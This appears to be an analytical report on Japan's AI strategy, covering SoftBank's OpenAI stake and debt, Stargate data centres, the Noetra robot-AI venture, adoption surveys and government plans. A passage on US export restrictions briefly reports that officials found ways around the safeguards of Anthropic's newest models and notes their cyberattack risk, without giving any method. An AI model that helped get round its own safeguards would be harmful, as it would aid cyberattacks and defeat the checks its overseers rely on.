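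That valuation is less independent than it looks, because it is almost exactly 11% of $730 billion, the price at which the Group itself had agreed to buy more shares a month earlier. Amazon and Nvidia accepted the same price, which is some evidence that it was reasonable, but both sell computing services or chips to OpenAI and gain when it has more to spend.

The Group aims to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings, and below 35% even in an emergency. It also promises to hold enough cash to cover two years of bond redemptions. If net debt were at the 25% limit, a 29% fall in the value of the holdings would raise the ratio to 35% without any new borrowing. OpenAI and Arm would probably fall together, since both valuations rest on the expectation that demand for AI will keep growing.

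In its latest quarter, July–September 2026, the Group lost 1.115 trillion yen (about $7 billion), after a profit of 2.5 trillion yen a year earlier. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, attributes the loss to worries about AI investments and reports that sales rose 16%. Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) is more specific, citing $3.7 billion of charges on power equipment for American data centres and lower values for holdings such as the e-commerce company Coupang. On that account, the loss is weak evidence of problems at OpenAI. But a 10% cut in OpenAI's valuation would cost the Group about $11 billion, more than it lost in the quarter.

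OpenAI's growth also seems to have stalled. In December 2026, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The $852 billion valuation is 17 times that revenue. Investors can defend such a multiple if sales double every year, but not if they stay flat for long.

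The critics are right about concentration, but they have less evidence that the Group is about to run out of money, since it refinanced $25.9 billion six months early. Macquarie's analysts still see long-term support in the Group's balance sheet, even though by November its shares had fallen by more than half from their June peak. But six weeks after the Group's last $10 billion payment to OpenAI, its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said this was not the time to invest aggressively.

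### Stargate and the power business

When Stargate was announced in January 2025, SoftBank took financial responsibility for the data-centre programme and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. SoftBank Group has since become a developer too, mainly through its American subsidiary SB Energy, which builds data-centre campuses and their power supply.

In January 2026, SoftBank Group and OpenAI each invested $500 million in SB Energy, to which the investment firm Ares had already provided $800 million. OpenAI leased a 1.2-gigawatt data centre that SB Energy will build and operate in Milam County, Texas (OpenAI, 2026), and SB Energy became a major customer for OpenAI's software. Because SoftBank owns part of both companies, it could lose on its OpenAI shares and on SB Energy's rent if OpenAI ran short of money.

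It is hard to tell how much of the announced $500 billion exists yet. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025) lists nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, but that figure includes sites where construction had not started.

| Stage | Capacity | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Target announced in January 2025 | 10 gigawatts | $500 billion |
| Planned by September 2025 | Nearly 7 gigawatts | Over $400 billion in three years |
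| Under contract | Up to 4.5 gigawatts with Oracle, 1.2 gigawatts with SB Energy | Over $300 billion in five years for the Oracle part |
| Under construction | Lordstown, Ohio (September 2025) and SB Energy's first buildings (January 2026) | No total announced |
| Running | Part of Abilene, Texas (September 2025) | No total announced |

A contract also does not guarantee financing. At Stargate's average of $50 billion per gigawatt, the Milam County site would cost about $60 billion, including chips. The $1.8 billion that investors put into SB Energy would cover 3% of that, so the developers, OpenAI or the chip suppliers must borrow or otherwise raise most of the rest.

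Stargate's running capacity is far below its 10-gigawatt target. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, with 946 megawatts for computing equipment. So no Stargate site can have been larger than that, and the programme would need more than ten sites of that size to reach its target.

Oracle, the American software and cloud company, has a larger share of this work than SoftBank. SoftBank's two sites, Lordstown and Milam County, made up at most 1.5 of the nearly 7 gigawatts planned in 2025. 董 reports that S&P cut Oracle's rating to the lowest investment grade in July 2026 and named OpenAI as a key credit risk because OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion contract backlog.

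SoftBank has already made one expensive mistake in the power business, taking a $3.7 billion charge after it changed its plans for buying generating equipment. The Wall Street Journal found that the Group had reserved far more power-plant turbines than it could use, according to Dow Jones. Goto said the Group had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reconsider whether it had chosen the best.

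### What Japan gets in return

If OpenAI succeeds, the Group's shareholders will make a great deal of money, and some of it will reach Japanese households and the state through investment funds and taxes. The Japanese banks Mizuho, MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui have earned interest on the bridge loan. These gains are real, but a successful investment in oil would have brought Japan similar ones.

Japanese companies also get help using OpenAI's products. In November 2025, SoftBank and OpenAI launched SB OAI Japan, a joint venture that sells a version of OpenAI's business software called Crystal intelligence. Earlier that year, SoftBank Group said its companies would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's technology. If all that money left Japan, it would equal about 7% of the country's 2024 digital services deficit.

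SoftBank Corp., the telecoms company, does more to build capacity at home. Its subsidiary SB Intuitions has trained a family of Japanese language models called Sarashina, the largest with about 460 billion parameters. SoftBank Corp. has also bought part of Sharp's former display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, to turn into a data centre.

How much know-how Japan will gain is harder to assess. SB Energy is learning to build very large data centres quickly, and its engineers could advise on similar projects in Japan. But they are learning in Texas, where land and gas are cheaper. The announced agreements also do not give Japanese engineers a part in designing OpenAI's models.

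The investment does very little to make Japan independent in AI. The models, the sites, the power plants and most of the chips are American. A shareholder with 13% could not keep OpenAI's best models available in Japan if the US government restricted them, as it did with Anthropic's in 2026. The stake makes more sense as a hedge, because it would pay SoftBank Group the most if American companies dominate AI and Japan has to rent what it needs.

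### Noetra's plan

Noetra is Japan's most expensive attempt to avoid that future. It began full-scale research in July 2026 with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Its core members, SoftBank Corp., Sony Group, NEC and Honda, have lent it engineers, as have the national research institute AIST and Preferred Networks. Its president, Hironobu Tamba, previously ran SB Intuitions. *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026) describes the company as a $6 billion state-backed bet.

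The state has offered up to 1 trillion yen over five years. The budget for fiscal 2026 (ending March 2027) sets aside 387.3 billion yen for domestic foundation models and physical AI, meaning AI that operates robots, vehicles and other machines. Unlike GENIAC, this programme concentrates on one developer and its own computers. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that public money will buy the roughly 27,500 Rubin GPUs for a site in Sakai. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028.

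| Target year | Planned model | Compute available |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 (to March 2027) | Language and reasoning model with strong Japanese | Machines of other providers in Japan |
| Fiscal 2028 (to March 2029) | One model for text, images, video and sound | Noetra's own cluster for the last ten months at most |
| Fiscal 2030 (to March 2031) | "Real-world Native AI" that understands space and physical properties | Noetra's own cluster for almost three years |

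The first model must therefore be ready before builders start on the cluster. The second model has little room for delay, because if construction ran six months late, about four months would remain to use the new machines before the deadline. Nvidia also expects to be selling newer chips than Rubin by June 2028.

Noetra aims at robots partly because its backers doubt that Japan can win elsewhere. 快科技 explains that American and Chinese companies keep investing heavily in the most advanced general models, and that Japan finds it harder and harder to catch up. Factories give Japan a better chance, because a robot model has to learn how objects move, how much force a part can take and what a fault looks like. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and METI both want Japan to use its manufacturers' data. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calls that data a national treasure, though Nvidia is also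 selling chips to Noetra.

The case is reasonable, but Noetra will still have to compete in general-purpose AI to some extent. A robot that follows spoken instructions needs a good language model, so Noetra's first target is a language model. It will have to spend time and money reproducing abilities that foreign models already have. Sakana AI plans to pre-train Sawara at about the same time, so Japan's few experienced engineers will have at least two large projects to choose from.

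Noetra will work with 13 institutions, including the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, on research into subjects such as image generation and cooperation between people and robots. It plans to offer its models widely to Japanese companies, within Japan's trade-control rules. Those companies could adapt the models with factory data that they would not send to an American supplier.

### How small is Noetra?

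SoftBank Group has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, about ten times the state's maximum support for Noetra of roughly $6.5 billion. The Group spent its money in about two years, while the state will spread its payments over five, so the annual ratio is closer to 24 to 1.

Comparing SoftBank Group's investment in OpenAI with state funding for Noetra makes Japan's priorities look stranger than they are. SoftBank bought shares that it may be able to sell at a profit, whereas the government's grant pays for chips and salaries. SoftBank borrowed on the strength of its own assets, and the government could not have ordered it to invest in Noetra instead. The state figure also excludes contributions from Noetra's 44 investors. Still, Japan's largest technology investor appears to have expected a better return from OpenAI than from building a domestic rival.

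Power gives a rough measure of computing capacity. Noetra plans a 140-megawatt site, about 15% of Colossus 2's 946 megawatts. Noetra's Rubin chips do more work per watt than the older chips in Colossus 2, but its 140 megawatts may include cooling, which Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 does not. Noetra's site will also open almost two years after Epoch AI's ranking, and by then the largest American sites will probably be several times bigger.

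The cluster would still change what a Japanese developer can attempt. At roughly 4 petaflops per chip in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 27,500 Rubin GPUs would provide about 110 exaflops, nearly twice the 60 exaflops that METI's infrastructure subsidies should create by the end of fiscal 2027. At 40% of peak speed, Noetra could complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in about a month, enough to train a large modern model. An American laboratory with a gigawatt site could complete several such runs in the same month and keep the best result.

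## The argument in Japan over whether the country has fallen behind for good

In its summary of the 2025 AI law, Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledges that the country lags in both developing and using AI. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in May 2026, describes a wide gap with other major countries in investment, adoption by companies and skilled people. People in Japan disagree about whether the country can still catch up, and about which kinds of AI it needs to catch up in.

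### Giving up on scale

Katsuya Uenoyama, who runs the Tokyo AI company PKSHA Technology, thinks Japan cannot win in general-purpose models. His *｢米中AI｣に規模では勝てない日本の《職人技》という活路* (Uenoyama, 2026) divides AI into a game of scale and a game of craftsmanship. He concedes scale to the United States and China, and asks whether craftsmanship could give Japan an AI-era Walkman. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because his company sells specialised AI to Japanese businesses, but the government has reached much the same view. Asia Times reports that Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, thinks Japan should rely on its data from elderly care, disaster response, factories and the decommissioning of the Fukushima nuclear plant.

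The main argument for giving up is that a financial lead compounds, because a laboratory with more customers can buy more chips, train a better model and win more customers. The government's draft AI plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), says that Japan's gap with fast-growing countries in AI use and private investment widened up to 2025, and that some countries with smaller economies were also raising their investment rapidly.

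Many Japanese commentators see this as part of a longer "digital defeat". Takuya Hirai, then the minister for digital reform, used the phrase in 2020 to describe the state's clumsy use of technology during the pandemic. The usual measure is the digital trade deficit, which METI also cites in support of GENIAC.

Japan can afford its digital deficit. 박 (2026), in *日 상반기 경상흑자 역대 최대*, reports a record current-account surplus of 17.4 trillion yen for January to June 2026, thanks to 20.5 trillion yen of net income from abroad, largely from investments. Daisuke Karakama, an economist at Mizuho Bank, has warned against taking comfort from such figures. He calls Japan a surplus country "in a mask", because companies leave much of their foreign income abroad and never change it into yen, while Japanese customers must keep buying foreign services. If he is right, the digital deficit helps to weaken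 the yen, which makes Nvidia's chips more expensive in Japan. But the deficit mostly reflects older spending on cloud services, software and online advertising, so it is weak evidence of who will win in AI.

The LDP has not quite given up on competing at the frontier. It wants METI to establish, by 2027, a foundation for AI agents "at the level of the top models" on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking. That target is not credible. Noetra's own computers will not be ready by then, so the company would have to match the world's best laboratories on rented machines, and the party does not explain how.

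Japanese developers have a better chance of competing on price. In June 2026 Preferred Networks released PLaMo 3.0 Prime, a model for corporate users that works especially well in Japanese. According to Asia Times, it reportedly costs less than half as much as comparable models from OpenAI and others. A company can build a business that way without ever leading in general-purpose AI.

### Robots as a "last chance"

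Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president, told Reuters that his company is a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI. 張 (2026), in *繞著地球看AI-從AI消費國到AI生產國*, quotes him as adding that there will be no way back if it fails. Tamba has a reason to say this, since his company depends on public money. But there is also a sound argument for hurrying. Once engineers have built a production line around one supplier's control software, replacing it is expensive, so the early winners could keep their customers for decades.

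His optimism rests on Japan's strength in robots. Stan puts the country's share of the industrial robot market at close to 70%, without giving a source. That figure is probably too high today. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, estimated that Japan made 45% of the world's supply in 2020. In 2024, it found, China installed 54% of all new industrial robots, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 57% of those. Chinese companies' sales at home therefore made up about 31% of the world's new robots. Japan shares the remaining 69% with European, American and South Korean manufacturers, so its share of units must be well below 70%. Its share by value could be higher, because its robots tend to be more expensive.

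Japan is weaker still in humanoid robots. In a July lecture, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2026) listed nine leading models, of which five were American, three Chinese and one Norwegian. SoftBank once owned Boston Dynamics, which makes one of them, but sold control to South Korea's Hyundai in 2021. Humanoids may matter less than ordinary robot arms, which are cheaper and already work well. But by funding humanoids, investors are also paying for a great deal of research on general robot control, and little of it is Japanese.

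The United States also has a substantial lead in software. Google and Nvidia both announced foundation models for robots in March 2025, more than a year before Noetra began full-scale research. The LDP says Chinese companies, with state backing, are mass-producing humanoids, cutting prices and spreading open-source models. Noetra therefore has to catch up with the Americans in models while Japanese robot makers face cheaper Chinese machines.

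Japan's best answer is its industrial data, but METI is still paying to make that data usable. The LDP adds that companies are reluctant to share it because they worry about privacy law and trade secrets. The party proposes "data factories", where test robots would generate training data on a large scale. Noetra also has to persuade competing manufacturers that a shared model will not leak their secrets to rivals.

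Foreign developers may find ways around the data shortage. The Cabinet Office lecture describes Nvidia's Cosmos, a platform that generates synthetic training data in virtual worlds because real data is hard to collect. If simulation works well enough, Japan's factories will give it less of an advantage. Simulation is least likely to replace real data where touch and force matter, as when a worker feels that a screw has gone in crooked. Noetra would be wise to focus on that kind of work.

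CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that the government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots in operation by 2040. That would require more than 700,000 new robots a year. In 2024, the whole world installed about 542,000 industrial robots, and Japan installed about 44,500. The target presumably includes many small service robots, but even so, Japan would have to adopt robots far faster than any country of its size has.

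The government also wants Japan to have more than 30% of the world market for physical AI. It expects public and private investment in the field to total 10.5 trillion yen (about $64.5 billion) by fiscal 2040, almost exactly the amount SoftBank Group has put into OpenAI.

Japan has a real chance of competing in industrial robots, the models that control them, and precision parts, because its companies already have the customers. The evidence that it could lead in physical AI more broadly is much weaker.

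### Weaker models that nobody can switch off

Tamba's second argument holds even if Japan doesn't win anything. If a foreign AI system controls a production line and the government of the country that supplies it suddenly restricts its use, the factory could stop. Japan would then be better off with a weaker model of its own.

In June 2026 the United States showed that such a restriction was possible. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within four days the US commerce department had blocked foreign access to them, reportedly because officials had found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order covered every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*). Anthropic withdrew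 the models in response.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the American companies Dragos and Cisco among the early testers who could still use a preview version. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Washington let American companies back in first, allowing Anthropic to supply some "trusted" ones about two weeks after the order, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*. ENISA's loss of access suggests that an alliance with the United States gives little protection.

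The order applied to Japanese users as it did to all other foreigners. The damage was probably small, since the models had been available for only a few days and few companies could have built anything important on them. The best-documented effect in Japan was commercial. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Sakana AI and the Chinese company 360 Security both offered their products as alternatives. The episode is strong evidence that Japan can lose access overnight, but it gives little indication of how much harm a long interruption would do.

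The LDP had prepared for this kind of problem a month earlier. Akihisa Shiozaki, a member of parliament, was central to compiling the party's white paper, according to News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy*. He and his colleagues reject both dependence on foreign companies and what they call "Made-in-Japan fundamentalism". They think owning a domestic general-purpose model is not enough on its own. They want "AI sovereignty", meaning enough control, bargaining power and spare suppliers to keep AI running in defence, infrastructure, public administration and advanced research. In other areas, they think companies should use the best technology in the world.

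Avoiding too much reliance on one company or model is a more sensible goal than making a Japanese copy of every American product. The government has already designed Gennai, an AI service for about 180,000 officials, with this goal.

Critics reply that Japan's domestic AI still relies heavily on foreign companies. 張 points out that Noetra depends entirely on Nvidia for its main chips and that Nvidia's chief executive was the first to speak at Noetra's launch. The criticism is fair, but a chip supplier has a different kind of power from a company that rents out a model. Anthropic could end access to its models in a day, but chips Noetra has already bought would work for years. An American embargo would stop Noetra from growing, though its existing models could continue to run Japanese factories.

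Other countries also depend on Japan, which gives it some bargaining power. By the LDP's figures, Japanese companies supply 78% of the world's photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical for making chips, and 53% of its silicon wafers. They also hold 28% of the market for chip-making equipment, second only to American companies. The party wants Japan to become so useful that other countries hesitate to cut it off.

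Such power is hard to use. When Japan tightened controls on photoresist exports to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies looked for other suppliers and the Korean government paid for domestic production. A similar threat to American chip companies would hurt Japanese exporters and could leave Japan without the chips it wants. The threat might deter a long embargo but would do little about an order that lasts two weeks.

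### Using foreign AI well

Some of the money for domestic models might do more good if it helped Japanese companies use foreign ones. This idea has influenced policy, though few politicians go as far as to say that Japan should stop building models. Shiozaki and his colleagues think the competition is fundamentally about how widely and deeply a country uses AI, as well as how good its models are. The draft plan similarly puts use before development, so that developers can learn what to build from problems in daily work.

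Japan starts from a low base. The communications ministry's 2025 white paper compares it with the United States and China. 环球时报's *日本政府吹了个大牛，被BBC狠狠打脸…* (2026), a gleeful article from a Chinese state newspaper, cites two further surveys, one by the payroll company ADP and the other by the University of Melbourne and the accountants KPMG. RYT9's *ญี่ปุ่นรั้งท้าย 6 ประเทศด้านความคาดหวังใช้ Generative AI* reports the results of a PwC Japan survey of about 3,000 people in six countries, conducted in February and March 2026.

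| Measure | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have used generative AI (communications ministry, fiscal 2024) | 26.7% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Companies that use it in some of their work (communications ministry, fiscal 2024) | About 55% | About 91% | About 96% |
| Workers who choose to use AI at work (Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) | 44% | – | 88% |
| Workers who use generative AI every day (ADP, 2026) | 8% | – | 26% |
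| Workers who have never used AI (ADP, 2026) | 43% | – | 2% |
| Respondents whose companies got better results than expected (PwC Japan, 2026) | 9% | 38% | 18% |

The official figures are old for a fast-moving subject, and online surveys often reach people who are unusually comfortable with technology. Still, Japan comes last in every row. The PwC result needs more caution than the others because it depends on how much people expected. That may be why China scores far below the United States despite its heavy use of AI.

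Japan's finance ministry reported in March 2026 that 75% of companies used AI, up from 11% five years earlier. According to 环球时报, the BBC questioned that progress, citing an OECD estimate that only 8.4% of Japanese workers use AI in their jobs. Both figures could be right, because a company may count as a user even if only a few employees have tried a chatbot. The OECD's figure is the better guide to whether AI has changed how people work.

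Adoption of generative AI is lowest in some of the industries that need help most. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) gives rates of 8.9% in health care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport, both of which are short of workers. A hospital employee told the BBC that patients' records were still on paper and called it the "Stone Age".

An American who sells AI systems in Japan told the BBC that his customers tolerate almost no mistakes, and that some would rather leave a job vacant than give it to a machine. The Thai business daily Krungthep Turakij, in *บริษัทญี่ปุ่นยังไม่กล้าให้ AI ทำงานแทนคน* (2026), also blames old computer systems and a shortage of digital skills. A domestic model would solve none of these problems, which is a strong argument for spending more on staff training and new software.

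The possible gains are large compared with the cost of foreign services. The government estimates that faster adoption would add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In an economy of more than 600 trillion yen, that is at least 1.2 trillion yen of extra output in the first year and about 3.6 trillion by the third. METI fears that the digital deficit will grow by 3.3 trillion yen between 2024 and 2030. If the productivity estimate is right, the extra output by the third year would more than cover that increase.

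The use and development of AI also depend on each other more than the debate suggests. Under the draft plan, specialised AI in offices, hospitals and factories would record what experienced workers know, and robot developers would later train on those records. If care homes and warehouses do not adopt specialised AI, Noetra will have less data for robot systems. The LDP adds that general-purpose models may eventually replace specialised ones, which would leave Japanese developers little time to profit from their head start.

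### The government's aim of third place

Japan's AI law took full effect on 1 September 2025. It promotes research and use, sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and imposes no fines on AI companies. The government adopted its first Basic Plan under the law on 23 December 2025 and began revising it within about six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that officials wrote the revision with the cyberattack risks of models like Claude Mythos in mind.

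Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced on 10 July 2026 that the AI Strategy Headquarters had agreed on a draft of the second plan (Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026). She promised concentrated investment in physical AI, such as robots, and in "vertical AI", meaning systems for a particular industry, such as software for hospitals, banks or factories. Although robots get most of the attention, the draft expects 23.1 trillion yen of public and private investment in vertical AI by fiscal 2040, more than twice the figure for physical AI.

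In November the government set a goal for Japan to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), it will declare this goal in its revised national security documents, where it will also call for less reliance on other countries and heavy investment in self-driving vehicles and physical AI.

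The aim is realistic partly because it is vague. 김 (2026), in *AI 뒤처졌다" 인정한 일본…소버린 AI 투자 규모 세계 2위*, reports that Japan already ranks second in the world for investment in sovereign AI. But it ranked last of 36 economies in ADP's survey by the share of workers who have never used AI. A country could come third and still be many years behind second place. The government would do better to specify which tasks Japanese AI must be able to perform and how long it must survive being cut off from abroad.

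### What "behind for good" would mean

Japan could make rapid progress in general-purpose models and still stay behind. If its best model were always three years behind the American frontier, Japanese companies in 2030 would have a domestic model about as good as the best American one of 2027. That would be good enough for a great deal of office work, but it would not win many customers who are free to rent the newest American model. Japan can therefore lose the market permanently and still be able to build useful models.

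Japanese companies could go on selling excellent robot arms and motors to factories while an American or Chinese company earns the profit from the software that controls them. Something similar happened in mobile phones, where Japanese manufacturers adopted Google's Android and most later left the business. No company yet dominates robot software, so it is too early to call Japan's industrial lag permanent.

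In security, too, the answer depends on the task. A ministry that wants to summarise secret documents needs a model that is good enough and runs on its own machines, and Japan can probably supply one. But in cyber defence, an attacker with a stronger model may find flaws that the defender's weaker model misses. The draft plan calls for checking important government systems with high-performance AI and working more closely with foreign governments and AI developers. The most capable models for those checks are American, so Japan would still need the US government's permission to use them even if Noetra met every deadline.
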